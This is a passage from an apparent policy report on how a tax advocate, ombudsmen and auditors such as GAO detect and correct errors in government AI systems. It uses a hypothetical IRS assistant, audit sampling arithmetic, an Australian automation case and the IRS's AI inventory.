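From 5 January to 31 May 2026, a period that covers the filing season, phone staff also could not use their electronic form to refer callers to TAS. The IRS's *Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) Changes to Form E-911 and TAS Procedures* (2026) instructed them to tell eligible callers to submit a request themselves and expect contact within 45 days.

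### From single cases to a pattern

A caseworker who cancels the courier's penalty has no particular reason to ask whether the assistant misled anyone else. TAS therefore has a separate branch for problems that affect many taxpayers, described in the IRS's *Systemic Advocacy Overview* (2025). Anyone inside or outside the IRS can submit a suspected problem to its database. For example, an IRS employee could report odd behavior by the audit model, and a tax clinic could report that several clients received the same wrong answer. Staff review and research the submissions and decide which deserve a project. They can act faster if a problem is causing immediate and significant harm to many people.

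This only works if somebody records what the cases have in common. TAS's exceptions for slow processing and identity theft use issue codes that describe the tax problem, such as "Processing of Amended Returns", not the computer system behind it, so cases caused by one faulty model could end up under several codes. Adding a field for any automated system involved would take little work, but caseworkers could fill it in only if the agency told them which systems were used in a case.

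Sending related cases to one place also helps. Temporary IRS guidance for TAS, extended in September 2026, is meant to centralise the cases of taxpayers affected by systemic delays. Its main purpose is to reduce individual employees' caseloads, but staff who see a hundred similar cases are also more likely to notice a common cause than a hundred people who see one each.

An embedded advocate can sometimes find a problem before it harms anyone. Before the IRS publishes new sections of its manual that may affect taxpayers' rights, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) has to clear them. An outside ombudsman would normally see those instructions only after a complaint. But the TAS review covers written instructions, so it can miss a problem that arises when an engineer retrains a model without changing the instructions.

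### Own-initiative investigations

An ombudsman who could act only on complaints would learn little about the audit-selection model. The International Ombudsman Institute recommends giving ombudsmen the power to investigate without a complaint, partly because people may fear the consequences of complaining or have no easy way to reach the ombudsman. Such an investigation can also cover a whole system, whereas one that starts from a complaint might be limited to one person's treatment.

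Australia calls these own-motion investigations. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Work Practice Manual*, staff find topics by following the media and looking for trends in complaints, although a single complaint can be enough. Agencies also report problems themselves. Staff then often write a paper setting out the method, rough length, advantages and drawbacks of each possible topic, and the Ombudsman chooses. The team sends the agency formal requests for information, may interview its employees, and shows the agency a draft so it can correct factual errors.

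All of these sources depend on somebody noticing a problem first. Own-initiative powers let a journalist, a charity or a worried official start an inquiry, as well as a victim. To find an error that nobody suspects, the ombudsman would have to use the same powers to demand a set of ordinary decisions and check them, as an auditor does.

### What an auditor's sample can find

An audit can begin without any sign of trouble. A congressional committee might ask GAO whether the audit-selection model is accurate, or an audit office might include the question in its own work programme. The auditors would get a list of all the model's decisions, draw some at random, work out from the underlying documents what each decision should have been, and compare that with what the model decided.

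A hypothetical calculation shows how this compares with waiting for complaints. Suppose an AI system makes 200,000 decisions in a year and 0.5% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. If 2% of the people harmed complain, as would happen if a fifth noticed the error and a tenth of those complained, there will be 20 complaints. If these are spread at random across 50 local offices, about 33 offices will get none, 14 will get one, and three will get two or more, so hardly any caseworker will see a pattern.

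A decision drawn at random has a 99.5% chance of being correct. The chance that 300 random decisions are all correct is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so an auditor who checks 300 has about a 78% chance of finding at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs to check 598 decisions. At two hours each, this would take one person about 30 weeks.

A sample with no errors also doesn't rule out a large number of wrong decisions. If 2,000 of the 200,000 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

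Now suppose that all 1,000 errors fall on one group of 2,000 people, perhaps couriers who changed their bank during the year. A random sample is just as likely to find an error, but it gives little evidence of who is harmed. On average, a sample of 300 decisions includes only three from this group, of which one or two are wrong. The chance of drawing at least two errors, so that they can be compared, is about 44%. But an auditor who already suspects that this group is affected can draw ten decisions from it. Half of the group's decisions are wrong, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

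| Check | Decisions examined | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 | 78% |
| Larger random sample | 598 | 95% |
| Sample from the affected group | 10 | 99.9% |
| Ten from each of 100 groups | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Inside knowledge can help identify the affected group. A caseworker might remember that the tax office changed how it matches bank accounts last spring, and that couriers have had trouble since. Complaints can also help identify the group if someone compares them. In the example, all 20 valid complaints come from the same 1% of people who received decisions.

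In practice, people also complain about correct decisions. If one in a thousand people with a correct decision complained, the offices would receive 199 more complaints, and most of the total would be unfounded. The affected group would still file about 21 of the 219 complaints, nearly ten times as many as its share of decisions would suggest. An analyst with all the complaints in one database could see this if the database recorded people's occupations and bank changes.

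The last row of the table is for an auditor who has no such hint and instead divides the 200,000 people into 100 groups of 2,000 and checks ten decisions from each. This works if the harmed people make up one of the groups. If the auditor divided people by region, the couriers would be spread across all the groups, and the check would be much like a random sample.

An office could also have another AI model check all 200,000 decisions. This would avoid the limits of sampling, but people would have to separate the real errors from the false alarms. If the model found all 1,000 real errors but also flagged 1% of the correct decisions, they would have 2,990 cases to review, of which 1,990 would be false alarms. That is still far less work than reading 200,000 decisions, and reviewers would quickly see the pattern among couriers in the real errors.

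### Speed and errors that look correct

Complaints can reach an advocate or ombudsman within weeks if the harm is obvious, as when a refund fails to arrive. They take longer when the error only shows up later. The courier got the wrong answer in March but didn't get the bill until November, and the assistant could have misled many others in between. Audits are usually slower. GAO's audit of DOGE's data practices, for example, took 18 months. But an audit can find errors that no one would have complained about.

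Both routes also assume that people can recognise a wrong decision when they see one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a recent Australian case that shows how this assumption can fail. A computer system cancelled the benefits of job seekers who repeatedly missed required tasks without a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate for each person. Nobody changed the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically as soon as an official recorded no reasonable excuse.

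According to the department's figures, 964 people lost payments this way. They certainly noticed the loss, but to complain about the actual error, they would have had to know that the law now required someone to consider their circumstances. Quality checks at the two responsible agencies missed the error because both agencies assumed that the automation matched the law. Auditors checking a random sample would have missed it too if they had judged each decision by the agencies' own rules, because every cancellation would have looked correct.

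Outside lawyers who were advising the employment department (DEWR) on another issue raised the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the change. The department paused these cancellations in July 2024 but did not brief the Commonwealth Ombudsman until 27 November. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare body, raised its own concerns on 6 December. ACOSS (2025) describes the investigation as a response to its complaint, but on the Ombudsman's account the department had come forward first. According to DEWR, the Ombudsman announced the investigation on 4 February 2025, and the first report followed in August. The investigation was fairly quick, but nobody told the Ombudsman about the problem until more than two and a half years after the change.

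A review of new staff instructions, like the one TAS carries out, would probably not have caught this error either, because the agencies left their instructions on cancellations almost unchanged. Finding it required comparing the new law with what the computer did. An overseer can do this whenever a legislature amends a law that an automated system applies, without waiting for a complaint or drawing a sample.

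## From a finding to a corrected system

An overseer that finds an error still has to get someone who controls the system to act. The Australian employment department kept cancelling benefits automatically for about ten months after outside lawyers raised the problem.

If the tax office's assistant misled the courier, the office can cancel the courier's penalty, but it would have to change the assistant separately. Neither step helps other people who already relied on the old answer, many of whom will not have complained. The office would have to look for them in the assistant's conversation logs, which may not show who they were.

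A change to an AI assistant needs more checking than a change to an ordinary program. Correcting a tax rate in a formula corrects it for everyone, but an assistant's answers can vary with the wording of the question. An overseer should therefore ask for a new test rather than accept an assurance that the problem is fixed.

### Orders for one taxpayer

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) can fix some problems itself. According to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Reports to Congress* (2021), the IRS has delegated routine powers to it, such as releasing levies in certain circumstances and approving replacements for lost refund checks. For anything else, TAS sends an Operations Assistance Request to the part of the IRS that can act. If that fails, it can issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order.

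The tax code gives this power to the National Taxpayer Advocate, who has delegated it to the local advocates and the managers above them. The IRS's *13.1.20 TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), a section of its staff manual, tells local advocates to consider an order when all of these conditions hold:

- the taxpayer is suffering, or is about to suffer, significant hardship;
- the hardship results from the way the IRS is administering the tax laws;
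- the facts and the law support relief;
- TAS cannot grant the relief itself;
- the IRS disagrees with TAS or has failed to act.

Significant hardship covers most of the situations in which TAS accepts cases, so a wrong answer from the assistant could qualify. The order can require the IRS to release a levy, or to take, stop or refrain from an action, but it cannot set how much tax someone owes. The courier's local advocate could order the IRS to release a levy that left the courier unable to pay rent. If the IRS disallowed the deduction, the advocate could only order it to reconsider or to review the case at a higher level.

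When an IRS employee is not following the agency's published guidance, TAS must weigh the factors for issuing an order in the way most favourable to the taxpayer. It is unclear whether this rule applies when an AI assistant contradicts the guidance, since the assistant is not an employee.

The official who receives an order must comply or appeal in writing. Outside TAS, only the Commissioner or the deputy commissioner can modify or rescind it, and the U.S. Code (2016) requires them to give written reasons. Until they do, the IRS may not take any action that would prejudice the taxpayer on the matters the order covers. This makes the order well suited to emergencies. However, it generally cannot go to the IRS's lawyers, and the head of criminal investigation can block one that might impede a case.

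TAS rarely needs to issue an order. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) counts more than 223,800 individual assistance requests in fiscal 2025 and 95 orders, or about one for every 2,400 requests. In one of the five previous years, TAS issued 4,062 orders. It attributes the latest fall to agreements that let it send the IRS many similar cases in a single request.

An order also achieves little if the IRS has no means of obeying it. In 2020 the IRS at first had no process for correcting most errors in its pandemic relief payments, so TAS could do little for people who had received the wrong amount. TAS began accepting more of these cases in August, after new programming let IRS staff make some corrections by hand. The same problem could arise with an AI system whose designers gave employees no way to override its output.

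### Changing the system from inside the IRS

TAS can also use its cases as evidence for a wider change. It noticed that complaints about refunds owed to people who had died were increasing, and worked with the IRS to trace them to an error in processing the form that relatives use to claim the money. These cases fell 30%, from 12,230 in fiscal 2024 to 8,539 in fiscal 2025.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) credits its own work for the fall. Its total caseload also fell, by 10.5%, so the correction may not explain the whole fall. Reducing delays in these refunds is still among its objectives for fiscal 2027, so the problem has not gone away. But this is a good example of what an embedded office can do without a formal order, and the same method could work for the assistant.

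If persuasion fails, the National Taxpayer Advocate can issue a Taxpayer Advocate Directive, directing the IRS to change a procedure or grant relief to a whole group of taxpayers. Nobody else in TAS can issue one. The procedure below comes from the IRS's *13.9.1 Procedures for Taxpayer Advocate Directives* (2025).

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Directive | The head of the responsible unit replies | 90 days, unless the Advocate sets another period of at least 15 |
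| Review of the reply | The Advocate accepts it or decides to go further | 60 days |
| Directive | The deputy commissioner ensures compliance, or modifies or rescinds it with written reasons | 45 to 90 days |
| Appeal | The Advocate appeals to the Commissioner | As long as the deputy had, up to 90 days |
| Final decision | The Commissioner ensures compliance or gives written reasons for refusing | 90 days |

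In urgent cases the Advocate can skip the first two steps, but the other three can still take 270 days. The IRS could therefore leave a Directive about the assistant, issued on 1 March, unresolved until 26 November, more than seven months after the April filing deadline. Until then, the IRS may continue normal operations as long as it does nothing that would make later compliance impossible, so the assistant could keep giving the wrong answer. An Assistance Order, by contrast, would protect the courier while officials argued about it.

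The Advocate must tell Congress about any Directive or Assistance Order that the IRS does not honour promptly. The U.S. Code also requires the annual report to list recommendations on which the IRS has not acted, with the reasons and the official responsible. An IRS executive who might ignore a memo may dislike being named in a report to the committees that write tax law.

Directives have a weaker legal basis than Assistance Orders. An IRS Commissioner created them in 1998 by delegating power to the Advocate. A 2019 law added the deadlines for compliance and appeal, but the power to issue Directives still comes from the delegation order, which a later Commissioner could presumably withdraw. The IRS eliminated the post of deputy commissioner in 2025, according to TAS, but the manual it revised that December still addresses Directives to the deputy. The statute allows the Commissioner to act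 in the deputy's place, but any appeal would then go to the same person who had refused the Directive.

The Advocate seldom uses this power. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2021) lists three proposed Directives numbered for 2020, one of which asked for a process to correct relief payments immediately. The Advocate neither issued nor proposed any in fiscal 2023 (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024) or fiscal 2025. Informal negotiation may have worked well enough in those years, or the Advocate may have decided that a slow procedure the Commissioner can overrule was not worth starting.

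### Recommendations from outside

An external ombudsman can normally only recommend a remedy, so it relies on the agency's reluctance to quarrel publicly with parliament's own investigator. The ombudsman can recommend both corrections, for example by asking the tax office to cancel the courier's penalty, retest the assistant and write to everyone the assistant may have misled.

If a British department will not put an injustice right, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can lay a special report before both Houses of Parliament. The Ombudsman did so in 2009 over Equitable Life, an insurer whose policyholders had lost money after failures by its regulators. The government had rejected the Ombudsman's proposed compensation scheme. After the 2010 election, a new government set up a scheme worth about £1.5 billion. The special report probably helped to keep the dispute going, but compensation still depended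 on ministers being willing to pay.

GAO cannot help the courier, but it can keep asking about the assistant for years. When it makes a recommendation, the agency's head has 180 days to tell congressional committees in writing what the agency has done. GAO publishes each recommendation's status and follows up until the agency carries it out or GAO decides the agency never will. Members of Congress can question officials about open recommendations at hearings and attach conditions to the agency's funding.

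This persistence suits changes that take several budgets to complete, but it depends on members of Congress who want to use it. GAO also needs records to confirm that an agency has done what it promised, so the refusals of 2025 and 2026 could weaken GAO's follow-up as well as its audits.

TAS used to follow up less thoroughly. In its 2021 review, GAO found that TAS published the IRS's replies to TAS recommendations once, with any plans and early steps, but did not publish updates in later years. Congress could see what the IRS had agreed to do but not whether it had done it. TAS accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one to publish updates, and its 2025 annual report lists an online recommendations tracker.

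Congress can also require a change by law. In late 2025 it enacted three of the Advocate's legislative proposals, including one that requires clearer notices when the IRS corrects arithmetic on a return. Unlike a recommendation, a statute binds the IRS, but Congress will pass one for few of the faults in an AI assistant.

### What acceptance rates count

The newest figures for the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) differ considerably depending on what it asked for. The last row comes from the IRS's replies in TAS's *2025 National Taxpayer Advocate Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

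| What TAS issued or recommended | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer Assistance Orders | Fiscal 2025 | The IRS complied with 75 of 95, two of them after TAS had modified the order |
| Changes to IRS manuals, letters, forms and other communications | Fiscal 2025 | The IRS adopted 387 of 476 (81%) |
| Changes to the handling of amended returns | 2025 report, with replies in 2026 | The IRS accepted one of seven in full and five in part, and refused one |

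GAO makes more than a thousand recommendations in a typical year, and after four years it counts the share that agencies have implemented. For most of the past decade that share was around three-quarters. The European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects, has instead counted how often EU institutions responded positively to its proposals. In the late 2010s they did so about four times in five.

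These percentages do not show which office is most effective. GAO's figure counts changes that agencies have completed after a long wait, while the European Ombudsman's includes promises to make changes. The recommendations also differ in difficulty. An agency can easily adopt a clearer sentence in a letter, but replacing the data behind an audit-selection model may take years and reduce revenue. Because each office chooses what to recommend, it could raise its percentage by recommending only what the agency already planned to do.

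Even one office's figures can produce very different percentages, depending on what is counted. The IRS fully accepted 14% of the recommendations on amended returns and accepted 86% at least in part. It complied with 79% of all the Assistance Orders in fiscal 2025, but with 100% if the 11 still pending and the nine that TAS had withdrawn are excluded.

Partial acceptance can mean very little. TAS asked the IRS to put the exact deadline for going to court on the notices it sends when it refuses a refund. Someone who misses that deadline can lose the refund for good. The IRS agreed "in part" but did not commit to printing the deadline. It promised to train employees to include the existing paragraphs, which describe a two-year period without giving the date, and to consider adding a sentence about where to send a form.

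Other partial acceptances achieved more. TAS had also asked for a standard way to extend the same deadline. The IRS quickly set one up for businesses that had six months or less left to sue over a refused pandemic tax credit claim, but it declined to create a central unit for all other taxpayers. A table of acceptances would score this reply and the one about notices the same.

An agency can also accept a recommendation in full and fail to carry it out. In 2023, when the IRS was taking nearly 19 months to resolve identity theft cases, the Advocate called the delay unconscionable and the IRS agreed to speed up. By April 2026 the average was about 20 months, which staff losses may partly explain. For the assistant, the equivalent would be a promise to "improve accuracy". An overseer would do better to ask for a set number of correct answers on an agreed test by a certain date, so that anyone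 could check whether the agency had met the target.

### Where each route stalls for a faulty assistant

Suppose it is now November and the IRS is about to take money from the courier's bank account, while the assistant is still telling other couriers that the expense is deductible.

| Office | What it can do today | How it can get the assistant changed | Where this stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer Advocate Service | Release the levy if its delegated powers allow, or order the IRS to hold off | Negotiate with the assistant's managers, then issue a Directive | The Commissioner can refuse, and the assistant can keep running for months |
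| External ombudsman | Ask the agency to wait | Investigate, recommend a change and publish the result | The agency can reject the recommendation or accept it and delay |
| GAO | Nothing for the courier | Audit the assistant and track its recommendations before Congress | The audit takes months or years, and Congress may not press the agency |

Only TAS can require the IRS to leave the courier's money alone that day. TAS probably could not use the same power to switch off the assistant, because an Assistance Order concerns relief for particular taxpayers. One order can cover many people, but TAS would have to know who they were, and it cannot identify people the assistant has not yet misled.

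TAS can probably protect taxpayers fastest by showing the assistant's managers the wrong answer and asking them to block that topic until they have fixed it. TAS already has a procedure for problems that need immediate intervention, and managers who had not noticed the fault would have little reason to refuse. If they refuse, TAS can issue a Directive and report the refusal to Congress. GAO can then conduct an audit, but none of these offices can switch the assistant off against the Commissioner's wishes.

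## Whether the public trusts and uses the office

TAS can stop the IRS from taking the courier's money, but only if the courier contacts it and gives it the facts. Whether the courier does so depends on what they believe about TAS, and few taxpayers have read the laws on its appointments or budget. *Perceived independence* is whether the public and legislators believe an overseer is free of the agency, whatever its legal position. Perceived independence was part of the case for the 1998 reform of TAS.

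### Where trust makes a difference

People who ask an overseer for help have to tell it about their affairs. An advocate trying to get the courier's penalty cancelled will ask for bank statements and a full account of the year. If the courier also earned cash that never went on the tax return, and expects the advocate to pass this information to the auditors, the courier may prefer to pay the penalty and keep quiet. Gottehrer and Hostina add that an agency could retaliate against people who complain, for example by withholding benefits.

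People also have to accept answers they don't like. If the assistant was right and the courier misread it, someone has to explain that the penalty stands. If the office seems to belong to the IRS, that explanation may sound like the IRS defending itself. The legal scholar Naomi Creutzfeldt (2016) argues in *A voice for change* that people who do not trust an ombudsman will not accept its decisions.

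Public doubts about an office's independence weaken its favourable findings more than its critical ones. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the audit-selection model is unfair, and an overseer that would always clear a fair model clears this one. If they believe the overseer would clear an unfair model only 10% of the time, their estimate should fall to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If they believe it would do so 80% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90). A critical report would convince them in both cases, because they believe the overseer would never criticise a fair model.

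An embedded advocate such as the Taxpayer Advocate Service has the job of taking the taxpayer's side, so some people will discount its criticism as partisan, but they have more reason to believe its praise. In June 2026 the Service praised the IRS for programming its systems to apply more than 100 changes to the tax code. In the same report, it harshly criticized the agency's delays in identity theft cases.

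### How TAS shows its independence

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Who We Are* describes "an independent organization within the Internal Revenue Service". Local advocates must say much the same at their first meeting with a taxpayer. They must also explain that the office reports directly to Congress, which is useful because most people would not guess it. But the notice does not mention that the Treasury Secretary appoints the Advocate, and an office that the IRS had captured would have to give the same notice. People who are too suspicious to arrange a meeting also never receive it.

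Calling an office "independent" may not reassure people much. The IRS Independent Office of Appeals reviews disputes between taxpayers and the agency. In its 2025 annual report, the Taxpayer Advocate Service listed doubts about that office's independence among the ten most serious problems for taxpayers, because such doubts undermine public confidence in appeals.

TAS's separate phone lines and postal addresses let people ask for help without first speaking to the part of the IRS they are afraid of. People know that someone else will answer, but not whether that person can stand up to the IRS. The separation is also incomplete. TAS's website uses the IRS's internet domain, and since 2025 most referrals from IRS employees have gone straight into TAS's case system, which fills in the taxpayer's details from IRS records. This saves time, but it may unsettle nervous taxpayers to learn that the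 advocate already has their file.

In August 2025 TAS also began taking all paper and email requests at one central location instead of at 75 local offices. A single address is easier to find, but some people may trust a nearby office more than a national one.

Even a separate address cannot prove that a letter is genuine. In 2026, scammers copied an IRS notice asking for bank details and added codes that led to fake forms. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, this made taxpayers hesitate to answer the real notices. Someone who has just received a fake IRS letter may well distrust a stranger offering to help with the IRS.

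Confidentiality is a more substantial protection. A local advocate may keep a taxpayer's contact secret from the IRS, so the courier could ask about the undeclared cash before deciding what to do. However, the advocate decides whether to keep the contact secret, and the courier cannot insist on it. Gottehrer and Hostina give the ombudsman the same control, and suggest that an ombudsman may drop an investigation if it would identify a complainant who has not agreed to be identified. TAS has a similar limit in practice, because it can hardly ask the IRS to release a levy without naming the taxpayer.

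Reports that go to Congress without prior review are the best evidence of independence, because criticizing colleagues in public can hurt the critic. In 2026 the Advocate went further and helped people claim money that the government was fighting in court to keep, which a captured office would be unlikely to do. A federal court had ruled in *Kwong v. United States* that the pandemic suspended certain tax deadlines, so the IRS might owe tens of millions of people refunds of penalties and interest. The government filed a notice of appeal. While the case was pending, the Advocate published a series of blog posts explaining how to claim the refunds before a deadline of 10 July, and asked the Treasury to extend that deadline by six months.

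These publications are limited as signals because readers cannot see what the Advocate left out, and most taxpayers learn about the reports from the news, if at all. The June 2026 report carries a notice that AI helped develop parts of it and that TAS staff verified those parts. This disclosure is welcome from an office that may have to criticize the IRS's AI, but readers have to trust that TAS checked the work properly.

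### What users think of ombudsmen

External ombudsmen are formally much more independent than TAS, but their users do not always trust them. *Trusting the middle-man* (Creutzfeldt, 2016) surveyed 3,190 people who had recently used one of 14 complaint bodies in the UK, Germany and France. The British public-sector bodies were the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) and the Local Government Ombudsman, which handles complaints about councils. The private-sector ones handled complaints about companies such as banks and energy suppliers.

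| British users who... | Public-sector ombudsmen | Private-sector ombudsmen |
|---|---|---|
| had confidence in the ombudsman | 12.4% | 50.7% |
| thought it acted according to the law | 15.3% | 54.7% |
| felt morally obliged to follow its recommendation | 10.1% | 35.7% |
| got an outcome in their favour | 10.4% | 66.4% |

The last row leaves out the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles far more cases than the others.

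The low confidence in the public-sector ombudsmen probably has a lot to do with how few of their users won. An ombudsman may be right to reject most complaints, but most of its users will then leave disappointed. Many are already frustrated when they arrive. Of the 272 PHSO users in the survey, 84.5% strongly agreed that they had spent a lot of time and effort trying to settle the problem with the service provider first, as did 79.8% of the 316 users of the Local Government Ombudsman.

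The comparison is not a fair test of the two sectors because, as Creutzfeldt points out, they receive different kinds of complaint, and upset people may be more likely to answer a survey. A complaint about hospital care can involve several organisations and a serious loss, while a wrong energy bill is usually easier to fix. Public-sector users also cared less about compensation and more about preventing the same thing happening to others, which an ombudsman who can only recommend changes may not achieve.

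Winning also explains only part of people's trust. Among users of private-sector bodies, 66% of Germans and 62% of Britons got a favourable outcome, but 66.8% of Germans had confidence in the ombudsman, compared with 47.9% of Britons. (The 47.9% differs from the figure in the table because the two comparisons weight the answers differently.) The gap was even wider for accepting the result, which 76% of Germans and 49% of Britons were very willing to do. Creutzfeldt attributes these differences to German ombudsmen being retired judges with lawyers on their staff, so people see the law behind their decisions. If so, an office might gain trust by showing its legal reasoning, which is hard for TAS while it cannot hire lawyers to work as lawyers.

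Who pays for the office seems to matter less to users than one might expect. Energy industry associations and a consumer federation help to fund Germany's energy conciliation body, which belongs to the group that German users rated highly. Britons, however, had little confidence in an ombudsman who answers to Parliament. This is only weak evidence, because the survey did not test funding separately.

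Across the whole survey, satisfaction correlated strongly with perceived fairness (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more weakly with the length of the process (0.31). Length no longer predicted satisfaction once the analysis accounted for the other answers. But people who lose may call the process unfair because they lost. Creutzfeldt accepts that perceived fairness and outcome are hard to separate, and the analysis included whether people got the outcome they expected but not whether they won.

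### Who knows about the office and uses it

Surveys of users leave out everyone who never found the office or did not trust it enough to use it. Most British adults had not heard of the PHSO. Creutzfeldt's respondents were over 50 on average, 63% were men, and about half of the British ones had a university degree. Families whom a tax model wrongly picks for audit may have little in common with them.

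Many people reach the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS). It received 229,760 cases in fiscal 2025, and its yearly total over the past decade has ranged from about 167,000 to 264,000. But caseload is a poor measure of trust, because more people need TAS when the IRS works badly, and some cases come from IRS employees or congressional offices, not from taxpayers who chose it. About 3.6 million people received their refunds late in fiscal 2025, and most of them never became TAS cases, partly because TAS does not accept all requests about late refunds.

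Tax professionals are more likely than their clients to know that TAS exists. That does not help people who do their own taxes, who filed 64.8 million of the 137.6 million electronic returns in the 2026 filing season. They may depend on the IRS to tell them about TAS. British public-sector ombudsmen rely on agencies in a similar way. In Creutzfeldt's survey, 27% of their users had heard of the ombudsman from the body they were complaining about. The tax office's AI assistant could mention the advocate whenever someone reports a wrong answer or a hardship. This would cost almost nothing, but the agency would control whether it happened.

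An audit office like GAO needs a different kind of trust because its most important readers are members of Congress, who decide whether to act on its findings. Few people ever deal with GAO, so its public reputation depends mostly on news reports and what politicians say about it. If one party comes to see GAO's head as the President's ally, and the other has already dismissed its audits as hostile, a careful report on an AI system may persuade neither.

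### Whether an inside office makes a harmful system look acceptable

Public trust in an embedded advocate might do harm by helping an agency defend an unfair system. For example, a tax office might keep an unfair audit model because it raises money. The advocate would help a few thousand of the families the model selects, and the office could answer critics by saying that anyone with a problem can go to the advocate. The families who complain most loudly would get relief, and the model would stay. This worry applies to TAS because, according to the Congressional Research Service, part of its intended role is to foster taxpayers' confidence in the accountability and integrity of the IRS.

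Research suggests that external ombudsmen have little effect on public opinion. *The Relationship between Ombudsman, Government, and Citizens*, by Van Roosbroek and Van de Walle, used three surveys of 626 people who had complained to Belgian ombudsmen to examine whether complaining changed their confidence in government. Creutzfeldt summarises this work, and later research on Belgium and the Netherlands, as finding no noticeable effect. That was disappointing for ombudsmen who hoped to rebuild trust, but it also means that ombudsmen do not easily make people trust a bad government.

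These findings do not remove the worry, because people may become more tolerant of one particular system even if their confidence in government as a whole stays flat. The agency also does not have to convince the public if it can convince a committee of Congress that the advocate is dealing with the problem. The Belgian study also found that ombudsmen can act as "change agents" who give early warning of problems. It is harder for the agency to use the advocate as an excuse if the advocate reports the model's faults to Congress instead of only settling cases.

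The other reply is that people in trouble need help more than they need an independent office. In fiscal 2025, 52% of the people who came to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (TAS) about a returned or stopped refund were in financial distress or about to be, as were 69% of the identity theft victims. Someone who cannot pay the rent is better served by an office inside the IRS that can get the refund released than by an independent one that will publish an opinion next year. If the inside office closed, people would lose this help and the IRS would still be using the model.

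Creutzfeldt's surveys support part of this reply. Results clearly mattered to users, but speed mattered less than the reply implies, perhaps because few respondents were about to lose their wages. Another Creutzfeldt study, *What do we expect from an ombudsman*, used answers from 2,775 users in Germany and the UK, who expected ombudsmen to be interpreters, advocates, allies and instruments. A classical ombudsman has to stay impartial, so it will disappoint people who want an advocate. TAS, which calls itself the taxpayers' voice at the IRS, comes closer to what they expect.

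People also want to reach someone who can solve their problem. In the 2026 filing season, the IRS's automated phone agents, or voicebots, completed only 17% of the calls they took, and most of the other callers asked for a person or hung up. This suggests what kind of help callers want, but it doesn't show who should oversee the voicebots.

None of the user surveys asked who should check a government's AI. Respondents were mostly judging how an office had handled their own complaint, which people can do fairly well from the letters, the explanation and the result. Taxpayers cannot judge in the same way whether an audit-selection model is fair to everyone. They have to rely on the overseer's findings, so they have more reason to care whether the overseer works for the IRS.

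## One tax agency's AI examined by three overseers

The tax office in the earlier examples is invented, but the IRS runs the same kinds of systems, and TAS, TIGTA and GAO all reported on them between 2024 and 2026. This case compares an embedded advocate (TAS), an inspector general (TIGTA) and a legislative auditor (GAO), but includes no external ombudsman.

### How much AI the IRS has

In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active *use cases*, or applications of AI to a particular business need, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 59 were meant to make the agency's own operations more efficient, 43 to find tax errors and fraud, and 24 to serve taxpayers. The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126.

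Other counts differ because people made them at different times and under different rules. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Reporting of AI Use Needs More Consistency, TIGTA Says* (2024) gave an earlier figure that included planned projects. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, counted the IRS entries in the Treasury's public inventory. The latest figure, from Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026), is approximate.

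| Date | Uses of AI at the IRS | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 10 | The first public list | GAO |
| February 2024 | 68 | Active and planned projects | Bloomberg Tax |
| December 2024 | 107 | The internal inventory; the public one had 49 | GAO |
| June 2025 | 126 | Active uses in the internal inventory | GAO |
| The next public inventory | 61 | Uses the IRS disclosed | FedScoop |
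| September 2026 | "Hundreds" | Not stated | Cohn |

The rise from 10 to 126 exaggerates how fast the IRS adopted AI. It started 84 of the 126 after June 2022, so the other 42 already existed when it published a list of ten. Some units were also slow to report what they had. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but it didn't add the tool to its inventory until June 2025.

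The public can see only about half of these systems. As of June 2025, the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as sensitive or as research that it did not have to publish. A charity or journalist working from the published list would not have known that those 65 existed. GAO worked from the internal inventory, so it could at least count them.

### What the inventory left out

GAO also found tools missing from the internal inventory. The IRS uses a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me uses AI to do so. The Criminal Investigation unit had listed none of the several contracted tools it had for gathering information online to build criminal cases. Its officials said the 2024 rules on commercial products were unclear and listing the tools might have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven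 uses.

The list may be missing more tools. About 80% of the listed uses involved a contractor, but as of May 2025 the IRS's procurement office had not searched its existing contracts for AI and had no plans to. Procurement officials said that contracts often describe the result the IRS wants without mentioning the technology, but an IRS official who had tried a keyword search thought one was feasible.

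GAO found the gaps by comparing the inventory with what it had learned in other audits, then interviewing the officials in charge. An auditor that returns to the same agency year after year has the advantage of being able to make such comparisons. TAS could have encountered the same systems through its cases, for example when a taxpayer could not get past the identity check, but neither the taxpayer nor the caseworker would have had much reason to suspect AI.

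Of the existing entries, 62 had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the use cases had no description of how the AI was supposed to benefit the IRS, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed.

One flawed entry concerned a model much like the invented one that scores tax returns. The IRS built it to help select returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose returns they think are likely to break the rules. The IRS put all three uses in a single entry. GAO said they should be separate, but the IRS disagreed because all three have a similar goal. GAO seems to be right, because a model that works well for one group of taxpayers may do badly on another, and a single entry can hide whether anyone has checked for this.

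### Governance before and after the staff cuts

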